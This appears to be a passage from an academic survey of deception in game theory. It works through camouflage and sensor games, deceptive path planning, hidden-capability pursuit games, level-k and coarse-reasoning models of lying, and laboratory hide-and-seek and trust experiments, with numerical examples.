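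The defender also cannot turn the sharper signal back into the duller one by adding noise, because both signals identify an all-out attack with certainty and noise would remove that certainty.

A defender's risk aversion also has different effects in the two regimes. A risk-averse defender hedges by splitting its force more evenly. In the noisy regime this helps the attacker, who responds by sending more force to the important location. In the revealing regime the defender's risk aversion doesn't change the attacker's payoff, because the defender's split must leave the attacker indifferent between the all-out and stealth attacks.

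### Showing some units and hiding others

In the game of Hespanha and colleagues, the defender is the deceiver. It divides three units between two equally valuable targets, and the attacker picks one target to strike. The attacker loses 0 if no unit defends that target, $c_1$ if one does, $c_2$ if two do and 1 if all three do. The defender can leave one unit in the open and camouflage the rest.

Without any sensors, the attacker can only toss a coin. The defender can keep all three units together, which gives the attacker an average loss of $1/2$, or split them two and one, which gives an average loss of $(c_1+c_2)/2$. For $c_1 = 0.4$ and $c_2 = 0.8$, splitting them is better for the defender, and the value of the game is 0.6.

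Now suppose the attacker always sees a unit in the open and never sees a camouflaged one. Hespanha and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reply. A blind attacker ignores what it sees. A naive attacker strikes the target where it sees no unit, on the theory that visible units mean strong defences. A counter-deceptive attacker strikes where it does see one, on the theory that the defender is showing off its weaker position. In the two-and-one layout, these replies cost the attacker:

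| Attacker's reply | Visible unit is at the weaker target | Visible unit is at the stronger target |
|---|---|---|
| blind (coin toss) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| naive | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| counter-deceptive | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The last two rows are matching pennies with 0.6 added to every payoff. Showing a unit at the weaker target is deceptive and works perfectly against a naive attacker, but it backfires against a counter-deceptive one. In equilibrium the defender gets 0.6, the same as without the display, because the attacker can hold its loss to 0.6 by choosing a target with a coin toss, whatever the defender shows, and the defender can guarantee 0.6 by showing nothing.

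Full control over the evidence therefore doesn't help the defender against an attacker who knows the defender controls it. The visible unit has no more effect than Odd announcing "I will play heads" in matching pennies, which Even ignores. It helps only against an attacker with the wrong presumption. If the attacker is certain to be naive, the defender gets 0.8.

### When the evidence leaks

Camouflage is rarely perfect. Hespanha and colleagues next give the attacker a sensor that detects each visible unit with probability $p$ and each camouflaged unit with a lower or equal probability $q$. It reports only whether it has found anything at each target. If a target has $n$ units and $s$ of them are visible, the chance of a detection is

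$$\chi(n,s) = 1-(1-p)^s(1-q)^{n-s}.$$

In the deceptive layout, the lone unit is in the open and the pair is under camouflage. The sensor is reliable if it still picks up the hidden pair at least as often as the visible unit:

$$\chi(2,0)\ge\chi(1,1), \qquad\text{or}\qquad 2q-q^2\ge p.$$

The reliability condition determines whether the attacker should trust what it sees. A naive attacker strikes the target where the sensor found nothing, and tosses a coin if the sensor found something at both targets or at neither. Against the deceptive layout, this attacker hits the stronger target with probability $\tfrac12\big[1+\chi(1,1)-\chi(2,0)\big]$. This probability is at most one half exactly when the sensor is reliable, and the attacker then does no worse than if it always tossed a coin.

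When $p = q = 0.8$, camouflage makes no difference, and the sensor detects the pair 96% of the time and the lone unit 80% of the time. A naive attacker hits the stronger target in 42% of cases, and the value falls from 0.6 to $0.42(0.8)+0.58(0.4) = 0.568$. If leaving a unit in the open raises its detection chance to 0.9, the defender does best to display its lone unit every time. The sensor is still reliable, so the attacker's best strategy is still the naive one, even though it knows about the trick. It now hits the stronger target in 47% of cases, which raises the value to 0.588.

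With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.3$ the sensor is unreliable, because it detects the hidden pair only 51% of the time. An attacker who stayed naive against the deceptive layout would lose 0.678, more than by tossing a coin. A defender who always used that layout would in turn lose out to a counter-deceptive attacker. In equilibrium, the defender leaves the lone unit in the open 35% of the time and hides everything the other 65%. The sensor then finds something at the weaker target with probability

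$$0.35(0.9)+0.65(0.3) = 0.51,$$

the same as at the stronger one. A detection now carries no information about which target is weaker, and the value is back at 0.6.

If the defender always hid all three units, the sensor would find the pair (51%) more often than the lone unit (30%), and a naive attacker would lose only 0.558. Deception through the display is therefore worth 0.042 to the defender. With perfect camouflage it was worth nothing, because no information leaked. *Application and Value of Deception*, a later chapter on the same game, describes deception as a way to remove information from the opponent's observations. These numbers fit that description, since the defender never does better than it would against an attacker with no sensor.

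### When the deceptive layout costs too much

The defender can deceive only by separating its units. This does not weaken the defense when two units defend a target nearly as well as three, but in other cases it can. With $c_1 = 0.1$ and $c_2 = 0.5$, a blind attacker loses an average of only 0.3 against the two-and-one layout, compared with 0.5 when all three units stay together, so the defender would prefer to keep them together.

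The same unreliable sensor ($p = 0.9$, $q = 0.3$) now greatly hurts the attacker. It detects three hidden units 66% of the time, so if the defender always kept them together, a naive attacker would lose only 0.17. If the defender always used the deceptive layout, a counter-deceptive attacker would lose 0.22. The defender does best by mixing the two layouts, using the deceptive one 81% of the time, which gives a value of about 0.34.

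The sensor is again useless to the attacker against that mixture, because the blind, naive and counter-deceptive replies all give the same value, 0.34. To achieve this, however, the defender spends most of its time in a weak defensive layout.

| $c_1$, $c_2$ | Detection chance, visible / hidden | Value | Defender's layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.8 | no sensor | 0.6 | two and one |
| 0.4, 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.6 | two and one, with the lone unit visible 35% of the time |
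| 0.4, 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.568 | two and one |
| 0.1, 0.5 | no sensor | 0.5 | all three together |
| 0.1, 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.338 | two and one with the lone unit visible (81%), or three together and hidden (19%) |

### Moving towards a secret goal

A moving agent gives away information with every step. If an attacker walks towards a gate, the guard can see the direction. The attacker can mislead the guard by taking a detour, but this takes time. Researchers in automated planning call the problem of choosing such a route deceptive path planning.

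Much of this research fixes in advance how the observer draws conclusions. Cao and colleagues describe a common rule, in which the observer expects the agent to travel efficiently and marks down each possible goal according to how much the path so far would have wasted on the way there:

$$P(g \mid \text{path}) \propto P(g)\,e^{-W_g},$$

where $W_g$ is the extra cost of the agent's moves so far compared with the best moves for goal $g$. On a grid where each step costs 1, a step away from a goal wastes 2, because the agent has to take it back. Suppose there are two equally likely goals and the agent's first step leads towards the decoy and away from the true goal. The observer's belief in the true goal drops to $e^{-2}/(1+e^{-2})$, or 12%. After a second such step it is under 2%.

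Planners use two main kinds of deceptive route. In an ambiguous route, the agent keeps both the true goal and a decoy plausible for as long as it can. In an exaggerated route, it heads for the decoy first. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) implements both and allows the decoy to move. Its exaggerated routes follow the moving decoy for a while before turning towards the true goal.

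Exaggeration looks very powerful against the rule above only because an observer who follows it never considers why the agent is heading for the decoy. Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Differential Games*, object that in such models only the deceiver optimises, against a naive opponent. Many of these models also reward the deceiver for the false belief itself, whether or not the observer acts on it. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) partly meets these objections. Its observer is still naive but acts on its beliefs, and the deceiver's objective depends on the results of those actions.

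### The Eater and the Mover

*The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023) lets the observer choose its own response. A Mover on a grid has to reach one of two piles of bananas, and only the Mover knows which. After each step, an Eater takes one banana from either pile or half a banana from each. The Mover wants to lose as few bananas as possible from the true goal. The Eater maximises the smaller of the two amounts it could end up with, one for each possible goal. If the Eater knew the true goal, it would eat there after every step, and the Mover's loss would equal its starting distance from that pile.

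Each step is either ambiguous, changing the distance to both goals equally, or explicit, bringing the Mover closer to one goal and further from the other. In equilibrium, the Mover takes a shortest path with all the ambiguous steps first. After an explicit step, the Eater eats at the goal the Mover has just approached. After an ambiguous step, the Eater adds the number of bananas it has eaten at each goal to the number of steps the Mover would still need to reach that goal. It then eats at the goal with the lower total, or takes half from each if the totals are equal.

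Suppose the true goal is four rows up and two columns to the left, and the other goal is four rows up and two columns to the right. Each goal is 6 steps away. Upward steps are ambiguous and sideways steps are explicit.

| Mover's route | Bananas lost at the true goal |
|---|---|
| four up, two left | 4 |
| one right, four up, three left | 4.5 |
| two left, four up | 5 |

Ambiguity saves the Mover two of the six bananas, because the Eater has to divide its efforts during the climb. Exaggeration doesn't help. The step to the right draws the Eater to the wrong pile for longer, which saves half a banana during the climb, but the Mover then needs an extra step to the left, which lets the Eater take a whole banana.

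Rostobaya and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A step towards the decoy always makes the Mover lose one extra banana later and never saves more than one. In their example, the Mover loses 4 bananas on the shortest path with ambiguous steps first, 5 on a shortest path with the steps in the wrong order, and 6 on a path towards the decoy.

The result depends on the Eater's caution. This Eater has no belief about which goal is real, so the Mover has none to falsify, as with the player in the repeated game who kept two running averages. An Eater that instead always takes half from each pile after an ambiguous step can sometimes do better. From one starting position, it gets 7 bananas instead of 6 if the second goal is real, but only 1.5 instead of 3 if the first is.

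### An observer who plays the odds

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, turn the same situation into a proper zero-sum game. The defender now has a prior probability for each goal, updates it by Bayes' rule using the attacker's actual policy, and maximises the average resources it places at the true goal. The roads can have different lengths, and a longer road gives the defender more resources to allocate.

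In equilibrium, the defender responds only to new progress towards the likelier goal, meaning how much closer the attacker gets to it than ever before. If a road of length 3 brings the attacker 2 closer than its previous best, the defender supports the likelier goal with probability 2/3 and the other goal with probability 1/3.

Under this policy, an attacker who wants the likelier goal always has a loss equal to its initial distance from that goal, whatever route it takes, as long as it avoids the other goal. An attacker who wants the less likely goal has a loss equal to the length of its route minus its progress towards the likelier one. In the grid above, suppose the left goal is the true one with probability 0.6. Both kinds of attacker climb the four rows while the defender backs the left goal. An attacker that then turns left loses 6, and one that turns right loses only 2. The average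 loss is 4.4, compared with 6 if the defender knew the goal.

Detours towards the wrong goal can be part of this equilibrium, although they were useless against the cautious Eater. An attacker with the more likely goal gains nothing directly from a detour, because all its routes give it the same payoff. It sometimes takes one so that the defender can't infer too much from seeing an attacker turn off. Bluffing with the 1 in Kuhn poker has a similar role.

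### Hiding speed to force a guess

Attackers can also hide their capabilities. In the game of Shishika and colleagues, two attackers run towards a circle while a defender rotates a turret at its centre to face them. The defender eliminates an attacker by pointing the turret at it before it reaches the circle, and tries to let as few through as possible. The defender knows that both attackers have the same top speed, but not whether that speed is slow or fast. When both sides are fully informed, attackers in games like this almost always do best by running at top speed.

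From some starting positions, the turret's best first move depends on the attackers' speed. If they are slow, it can catch both by turning clockwise first. If they are fast, it can catch only one, and only by turning anticlockwise. The number of attackers who get through is then:

| Turret's first turn | Slow attackers | Fast attackers |
|---|---|---|
| clockwise | 0 | 2 |
| anticlockwise | 1 | 1 |

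The turret can benefit from waiting to learn whether the attackers are fast or slow, so fast attackers move at the slow speed. They also have to head in a direction that slow attackers would choose, because any other direction would reveal that they are fast. In the strategy from Shishika and colleagues, both kinds move slowly along the path that would be best for a fast attacker. As they approach, the range of angles from which the turret can still carry out either plan shrinks to nothing, and the turret has to guess which kind it faces. If it turns clockwise and the attackers are fast, they speed up and both get through.

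The attackers risk nothing by this. Fast attackers can still get one through even if the turret guesses correctly, which is all they could have guaranteed if it had known their speed. Slow attackers also benefit from the turret's uncertainty, since a turret that plays safe lets one of them through. Shishika and colleagues don't say how the turret should guess, because its preferences depend on the application. If only the average number of breaches matters, a turret that assigns probability $r$ to the attackers being fast expects $2r$ breaches from turning clockwise and 1 from turning anticlockwise, so it should turn clockwise only if $r$ is below one half.

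The turret can sometimes avoid this dilemma. There may be a zone of angles from which it could still catch either attacker even if both are fast. Inside that zone, it can follow the plan for slow attackers and still be certain of one catch. While the attackers run slowly, each edge of the zone moves inwards at a rate of the slow speed divided by the fast speed, and the turret turns at a rate of 1. If the speeds are 0.3 and 0.7, a turret one radian from the centre of the zone can get there in time if the zone initially extends at least 0.43 radians on either side of the centre. The attackers then gain nothing by hiding how fast they can run.

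### Secrets on both sides

In the games above, one player deceives and the other observes. *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) gives both players a secret. Blue travels through a road network to one of two goals and tries to keep its total cost low. Red tries to raise that cost by changing the roads, for instance by blocking some. Blue doesn't know which changes Red can make, and Red doesn't know which goal Blue is heading for. They take turns and see each other's moves.

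The game has no fixed length, which makes it hard to solve. Rostobaya and colleagues start with a small version in which each player has only one simple policy. They solve it, add each player's best reply to that solution as a new policy, and repeat until neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by switching policies.

In their example, Red is a common type with probability 0.8 and a rare type with probability 0.2. Suppose first that only Red has a secret. The rare type could raise Blue's costs immediately by making a change at the start that the common type can't make. In equilibrium, it gives up this gain and copies the common type. Blue then takes a route that costs 14 against the common type and 29 against the rare one, for an average of 17. That average is 17% higher than it would be if Blue knew Red's type.

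Blue's belief stays at 80% to 20% until Red reveals itself. Red wants Blue to take an inefficient route, and these odds already lead Blue to take one. Red therefore has no reason here to push Blue's belief towards 50–50, where uncertainty is greatest, although some earlier work assumed that a deceiver should.

If only Blue has a secret, each type of Blue sometimes takes its own best route and sometimes sets out along the other type's. Blue imitates the other type 11% of the time when heading for the first goal and 81% of the time when heading for the second. Red has to choose which roads to damage before the routes separate, so it randomises. Against the common type of Red, Blue's average cost falls from 19.6 to 14.5.

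To compare secrets on one side and on both, Rostobaya and colleagues averaged over all the types:

| Who has a secret | Blue's average cost |
|---|---|
| nobody | 18.76 |
| only Red | 20.3 |
| only Blue | 14.7 |
| both | 18.41 |

Having a secret lowers Blue's cost by 22% if Red has none, but by only 9% if Red has one too. Red's secret raises Blue's cost by 8% if Blue has none and by 25% if Blue has one. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that these percentages can never both rise or both fall when the other player also has a secret. Both changes depend on whether $18.76 \times 18.41$ (Blue's costs when neither player has a secret and when both do) is larger than $20.3 \times 14.7$ (its costs when only Red has one and when only Blue does), and the inequality that makes one player's percentage rise makes the other's fall.

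Blue's secret loses value because Blue also has to protect itself against Red's secret. When Red has no secret, a policy designed purely to hide Blue's goal beats a policy with no deception by 4.06. Blue's equilibrium policy for the game with two secrets beats the policy with no deception by only 0.32 against the same Red.

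## Opponents who reason a few steps or misunderstand the game

The players in Rostobaya and colleagues' road network know exactly how often each type of opponent would take each road. Real opponents rarely know that much. They predict using rules of thumb, averages from past experience, or an incomplete list of the other side's moves. Each method produces errors that a deceiver can anticipate.

### Reasoning one step at a time

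Level-k theory describes people who reason only a few steps about their opponents. A level-0 player acts on instinct. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. Players above level 0 respond sensibly to their beliefs, but those beliefs are usually wrong because they assume their opponents reason exactly one step less than they do.

Most people reason for one to three steps, according to the evidence Crawford (2014) reviews in *Behavioural Economics*. In the best-known experiment, Rosemarie Nagel's from 1995, between 15 and 18 people each guessed a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to half the average won a prize. If everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is, the only possible guess is 0. But someone who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should guess 25. One more step of reasoning gives 12.5, and another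 gives 6.25. Guesses clustered around these numbers, and nobody guessed 0 in the first round.

In that game each extra step at least leads closer to the equilibrium. In matching pennies it leads nowhere. Suppose both players think that instinct favours heads:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (wants to match) | heads | tails | tails | heads |
| Odd (wants to differ) | tails | tails | heads | heads |

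The cycle starts again at level 5. No level of reasoning produces the half-and-half mixture that would make a player safe, so an opponent who knows the player's level wins every time.

### A message before an attack

Crawford used this kind of reasoning to explain lies about intentions, in a model published in 2003. Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, takes the Normandy landings of 1944 as the example. The Allies feinted at Calais and attacked at Normandy, and Crawford objects that Hendricks and McAfee's model leaves it to chance which place gets the feint. In Crawford's game, the sender attacks one of the two places and the receiver defends one. The table shows the sender's gain, which is also the receiver's loss:

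| | Receiver defends Normandy | Receiver defends Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Sender attacks Calais | $a$ | 0 |
| Sender attacks Normandy | 0 | 1 |

An undefended Calais is the easier target, so $a > 1$. Before the players choose, the sender announces "Calais" or "Normandy". The announcement doesn't itself change the payoffs, and the sender is free to act against it.

If both players are fully rational and know it, the receiver ignores the announcement. The sender attacks Calais with probability $1/(1+a)$, the receiver defends Normandy with the same probability, and the sender earns $a/(1+a)$ on average. At $a = 1.4$, the sender attacks Calais 42% of the time and earns 0.58.

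Crawford adds simpler players, who start by assuming that people tell the truth. The simplest receiver believes the message. A sender facing that receiver does best by lying, a receiver facing a liar does best by assuming the opposite of the message, and a sender facing that second receiver does best by telling the truth. However many steps they reason, simple senders are therefore either liars or truthtellers, and simple receivers are either believers or inverters. Simple senders all expect to fool the receiver, so they attack Calais, where a successful attack is worth more. Liars announce Normandy and truthtellers announce Calais.

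The remaining players are sophisticated, which means that they know how common each type is and respond optimally. Let $r_b$, $r_i$ and $r_s$ be the shares of believers, inverters and sophisticated players among receivers, and suppose that believers outnumber inverters. A sophisticated sender has two promising plans:

- Announce Normandy and attack Calais. Only the believers defend the wrong place, so the sender earns $a\,r_b$.
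- Announce Calais and attack Normandy. Believers defend Calais, and so do sophisticated receivers, so the sender earns $r_b + r_s = 1 - r_i$.

The second plan is the historical feint, and it is better when $a\,r_b + r_i < 1$.

Sophisticated receivers have accurate beliefs about the feint but defend Calais anyway, and so lose to it. An announcement of "Calais" could come from a truthteller, who would gain $a$ if Calais were undefended, or from a sophisticated sender, who gains only 1 at Normandy. If $s_t$ and $s_s$ are the shares of truthtellers and sophisticated players among senders, defending Calais is better as long as $s_s < a\,s_t$.

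Crawford works out the conditions for $a = 1.4$, with three believers for every inverter and three liars for every truthteller. The first condition becomes $1.4\,r_b + r_b/3 < 1$, so believers must make up less than 58% of receivers. Truthtellers are a quarter of the unsophisticated senders, so the second condition becomes $s_s < 1.4(1-s_s)/4$, and sophisticated players must make up less than 26% of senders. If believers exceed 58%, the sophisticated sender does better by announcing Normandy and attacking Calais.

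Crawford's formulas also show who pays. Suppose 30% of receivers are believers, 10% are inverters and 60% are sophisticated:

| Player | Payoff if 20% of senders are sophisticated | Payoff if 70% of senders are sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated sender | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Liar | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Truthteller | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Sophisticated receiver | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| Inverter | −0.28 | −0.58 |
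| Believer | −1.04 | −0.58 |

When sophisticated senders are scarce, they earn far more than the game's value of 0.58, mostly because believers and sophisticated receivers both defend Calais. When they make up 70% of senders, this advantage disappears. If they all announced Calais and attacked Normandy, sophisticated receivers would start defending Normandy. They therefore randomise so that the chance of an attack on Calais is 42% whichever message the receiver hears. The receiver then loses the same on average by believing the message, inverting it or ignoring it, so senders can't exploit even the most gullible receivers.

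In intermediate cases, sophisticated senders randomise their message and keep an advantage, though a smaller one. Crawford suggests that sophisticated players would become more common while they earn more than the others, until payoffs are about equal and all types can coexist.

### Hide-and-seek in the laboratory

Crawford's senders profit only if receivers really are predictable. Experiments by Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller in the 1990s suggest that people can be, even in a zero-sum game that takes one sentence to explain. One player hides a prize in one of four boxes, labelled A, B, A and A, and the other opens one box. In equilibrium both choose at random, and the seeker finds the prize 25% of the time. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, report what 53 hiders and 62 seekers did:

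| | First box (A) | Second box (B) | Third box (A) | Fourth box (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| Seekers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

The third box is the least conspicuous because it has an ordinary label and isn't at either end of the row. Hiders chose it most often, and seekers looked there even more often. At these frequencies, a randomly chosen seeker finds a randomly chosen hider's prize 32% of the time. A seeker who knew the hiders' habits would always open the third box and win 40% of the time. A hider who knew the seekers' habits would hide the prize in the fourth box and lose 11% of the time.

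The pattern recurred in five similar versions of the game. Some ordered the labels differently or numbered the boxes from 1 to 4, and in some the hidden object was a mine that the other player wanted to avoid. Crawford and Iriberri pooled all six versions, swapping the roles in the mine games. Of the 624 players who wanted to avoid a match, 37% chose the inconspicuous box, as did 46% of the 560 who wanted a match.

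Crawford and Iriberri explain this with level-k reasoning. They assume that players instinctively favour the conspicuous boxes, the B and the two ends. Level-1 hiders avoid those and use the third box. Level-2 seekers expect this and look there. Level-2 hiders and level-3 seekers each split their choices between the second and third boxes, and everyone else avoids the third. In the best fit, 19% of players are at level 1, 32% at level 2, 24% at level 3 and 25% at level 4. The model therefore predicts that $19 + 32/2 = 35\%$ of hiders and $32 + 24/2 = 44\%$ of seekers choose the third box, close to the real figures. It also explains why seekers favour the box more than hiders do, without assuming that seekers are cleverer.

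The explanation is in dispute. If instinct depends only on the labels, the same assumptions about instinct should work in other games with those labels. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, tested this in hide-and-seek and in games where both players wanted to match or both wanted to differ, and did not confirm it. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, measured in four ways how conspicuous the options were, and the model failed to explain people's choices with any of the four measures. Crawford and Iriberri themselves found that several rival models fit the original data slightly better, though they consider those models less plausible.

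A deceiver does not need the explanation, because the frequencies alone are enough to choose which box to use. But the frequencies come from people's first attempts at the game, before they had any chance to learn.

Children and adolescents are predictable too. *The development of randomization and deceptive behavior in mixed strategy games* (2022) describes a hide-and-seek game for 7- to 16-year-olds in which the locations had different, known values. The game was not zero-sum, and in equilibrium seekers should favour the most valuable location. The vast majority of seekers did, but most hiders favoured it too.

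### Correct averages, wrong conclusions

Experience may not correct a bad first guess, because it often comes in summary form. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, argues that people in complex environments can't gather enough evidence about each situation separately, so they rely on aggregate statistics about what others do. Even an accurate average can mislead someone who applies it to a particular case.

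*Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) bases its account of deception on this mistake. In their model, a coarse player groups several situations together, knows the opponent's average behaviour across them, and assumes the opponent behaves that way in each one. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this with the fundamental attribution error in psychology, the tendency to underestimate how much people's behaviour depends on their situation.

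One of their examples concerns eye contact. Suppose that honest people always look others in the eye, while manipulative people do so only when they have something to gain, say in 20% of their encounters. If half of all people are honest, someone who uses the average figures will conclude from eye contact that a person is honest with probability

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.83.$$

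But when there is something to gain, everyone makes eye contact, so eye contact carries no information and the right answer is still 0.5. The observer knows that there is something to gain in this encounter, and the observer's only mistake is using a figure that also covers encounters with nothing to gain.

The same mistake can cost a player money in a zero-sum game. In Ettinger and Jehiel's main example, a row player and a column player play this game twice and add up the payoffs. The entries are the row player's gains:

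| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 3 |
| Down | 0 | 7 |
| Bottom | 5.5 | 0 |

In equilibrium, the row player plays up with probability 7/9 and down with probability 2/9. This is worth 35/9 per round, or about 7.8 over both rounds.

Now suppose half of all row players are rational and half are coarse. A coarse row player knows only how often the column player goes left over the whole game. The column player is coarse as well, but knows separate averages for the two types of row player. The following behaviour is then stable:

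1. In round one, both types of row player choose up, and the column player chooses left. The row player gains 5.
2. In round two, the column player switches to right. The coarse row player chooses up again and gains 3, while the rational one chooses down and gains 7.

The column player's averages are correct. Coarse row players always choose up, and rational ones choose up half the time. After seeing up in round one, the column player applies Bayes' rule to these averages and concludes that the row player is coarse with probability

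$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12} = \frac23.$$

The expected chance of up in round two is then $\tfrac23 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac56$. The column player would lose $\tfrac56 \times 5 \approx 4.2$ on average by going left and $\tfrac56 \times 3 + \tfrac16 \times 7 \approx 3.7$ by going right, and so goes right.

In fact, both types always choose up in round one, so the column player learns nothing from seeing it. The true chance of up in round two is one half, not five sixths. The column player loses 5 on average by going right, twice as much as by going left.

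Over both rounds the rational row player earns 12, the coarse one earns 8, and the column player loses 10 on average. The rational player gives up a little payoff to deceive, because choosing bottom in round one would have earned 5.5. The column player could have limited the average loss to 7.8 by playing the equilibrium mixture and ignoring the row player's type.

Ettinger and Jehiel contrast this with Crawford's model, in which the victims follow fixed rules and the players who draw inferences understand everyone's policy. The column player here draws inferences and responds optimally to them, but still gets less than the security value.

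### Telling the truth until it matters

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested the theory by having students in Paris play a game of 20 periods. In each period, the sender learned whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and told the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then picked a number between 0 and 1, earned more the closer it was to the hidden number, and found out whether the sender had lied. The sender earned whatever the receiver missed out on. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

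One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The others were people, and the software made them lie in about half of the periods but let them choose which ones. Receivers knew both facts.

A coarse receiver assumes that a human sender lies half the time in every period. Four true messages in a row then look like strong evidence of a machine. The probability that the sender is human falls from 0.8 to

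$$\frac{0.8 \times (1/2)^4}{0.8 \times (1/2)^4 + 0.2} = 0.2,$$

so the receiver sees only a 10% chance of a lie in period five. A sender who understands this will tell the truth four times and lie in the fifth. Against a coarse receiver, this tactic earns the sender 4.4 points over the first five periods, compared with 2.4 for a sender who lies at the start.

Rational receivers would anticipate this tactic. If both sides were rational, about 15% of human senders would use it, and it would earn no more than the other strategies they would use. In the experiment, 27.5% used it, so a receiver was more likely to meet a human deceiver than a machine. Over the first five periods, the tactic earned 362 points, compared with 297 for senders who lied earlier (points are multiplied by 100).

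Of the receivers who had seen four true messages, 59% trusted the sender at least as much in period five as before, though Ettinger and Jehiel allowed for one small deviation along the way. Another 24% grew more trusting until period four and then became cautious. The trusting group earned 627 over the five periods and the cautious group earned 701. A receiver who ignored every message and always answered one half would have earned 675.

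Ettinger and Jehiel conclude that about three quarters of the players were coarse. They chose that share to fit the senders' behavior. If every rational sender uses the tactic and coarse senders do so only by chance, then $0.25 + 0.75/32 \approx 27\%$ of senders use it. But the same share also roughly predicts how many receivers were cautious (24%) and gives a predicted payoff of 371 for the tactic, near the actual 362. The prediction for senders who lied earlier is less accurate (235, against an actual payoff of 297).

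The results also held up when Ettinger and Jehiel changed the rules:

| Change | Human senders who used the tactic |
|---|---|
| none | 27.5% |
| machines are 10% of senders | 25% |
| period five counts ten times as much | 19% |
| senders can lie as often as they like | 28% |
| receivers know that human senders want to mislead them | 21% |
| the game ends after period five | 5% |

If the players were rational, halving the share of machines should have roughly halved the use of the tactic, to about 7.5%, but it barely changed.

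Knowing the senders' motives eventually helped receivers. They played the 20-period game five times, and in the first two games the tactic still earned senders 386, compared with 278 for other approaches. In the last three games it earned only 285. Ettinger and Jehiel found no clear sign that receivers as a group learned when they didn't know the senders' motives.

Neither theory explains the last row. Rational players should behave the same in the first five periods whether or not more periods follow, and the model with coarse players also predicts much more deception than 5%. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that people might reason differently about a key moment that is also the last one, but acknowledge that they have no good explanation.

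### When the opponent does not know the move exists

Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers know that the sender can lie in period five, but they misjudge how likely a lie is. Other opponents are wrong about the rules because they don't know that a certain move is possible.

Theorists model this with a hypergame, in which each side plays the game it perceives. Let $G$ be the true game and $G^2$ the game as player 2 sees it, with some of player 1's moves missing. If player 1 also knows what player 2 is missing, the hypergame is

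$$H^2 = \big((G, G^2),\, G^2\big).$$

Player 1 knows both games, and player 2 knows only the second. This differs from ordinary hidden information. A poker player who can't see a card can list the possibilities and give each a probability, but someone who has never thought of a move can't list it or give it a probability.

Shi, Han and Fu study how to exploit such an opponent in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*. Each player tries to reach a goal before the other does. Both can see the positions, but player 2 can't see player 1's moves directly. Player 1 starts with the equilibrium policy for $G^2$, so play looks just as player 2 expects. At some point player 1 switches for good to $\pi_1$, the equilibrium policy for the true game, which can use the hidden move. The value of deception for a switching plan $\pi^{\text{sw}}$ is

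$$\min_{\tilde\pi_2}\, u_1(s_0, \pi^{\text{sw}}, \tilde\pi_2) - u_1(s_0, \pi_1, \pi_2).$$

Here $u_1$ is player 1's payoff from the starting position $s_0$, and $\pi_2$ is player 2's equilibrium policy in the true game. The second term is what player 1 would get if player 2 knew about every move. A move can be useful even when player 2 knows about it, so subtracting this term leaves only the benefit of keeping the move secret.

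The formula takes a minimum because player 1 can't fully predict player 2. Until player 2 notices something wrong, player 1 can expect player 2 to follow the equilibrium policy for $G^2$. Once player 2 has learned the missing moves, player 1 can expect $\pi_2$. In between, player 2 knows that $G^2$ is wrong but doesn't know the true game, so player 2 has no game to solve and could react in any way. This stage may never end if player 2 sees only the positions. The formula therefore uses the reaction that is worst for player 1.

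Shi and colleagues make planning manageable by assuming that player 1 receives the equilibrium value of the true game from the moment player 2 notices. This estimate is cautious because the equilibrium policy guarantees player 1 that value, and a confused opponent may well concede more. The plan is therefore worth at least its calculated value.

Player 1 also needs to predict how long player 2 will take to notice. Shi and colleagues assume that player 2 keeps a running score of how badly the game fits expectations. After each change of position, the new score is

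$$d_n = \max\left(0,\; d_{n-1} + \log\frac{P_1}{P_0}\right),$$

where $P_0$ is the probability of that change under the policy player 2 expects, and $P_1$ its probability after the switch. Player 2 raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold, which is 2 in most of the experiments. With natural logarithms, three changes in a row that are each twice as likely after the switch are enough, because $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$. A visible change that $G^2$ rules out altogether would raise the alarm at once. To compute $P_1$, player 2 would have to know the policy that player 1 is going to switch to. Shi and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but it makes the opponent harder to fool, which keeps the estimate cautious.

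### Waiting for the opponent to commit

Shi and colleagues test the method on a small football game with three rows and five columns. The players move one cell at a time, and each tries to carry the ball to the other's end. If they move to the same cell, each has an even chance of getting the ball. Player 1 also has a hidden move, a jump of two cells downwards.

In one position, player 2 has the ball and thinks that stepping left guarantees a win. If player 2 knew about the jump, that step would look like a mistake, because player 1 can land in the same cell and take the ball half the time. Player 1 therefore waits until player 2 is about to step left, then switches.

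Waiting isn't always best. In another version, player 1's hidden ability is to pass through a cell that player 2 takes for a wall. Player 2 expects player 1 to go along the top row and moves to block it. Player 1 has to head for the bottom corridor at once, so it switches at the start and uses the hidden move several steps later. Player 2 can see immediately that something is wrong but can't tell what it is.

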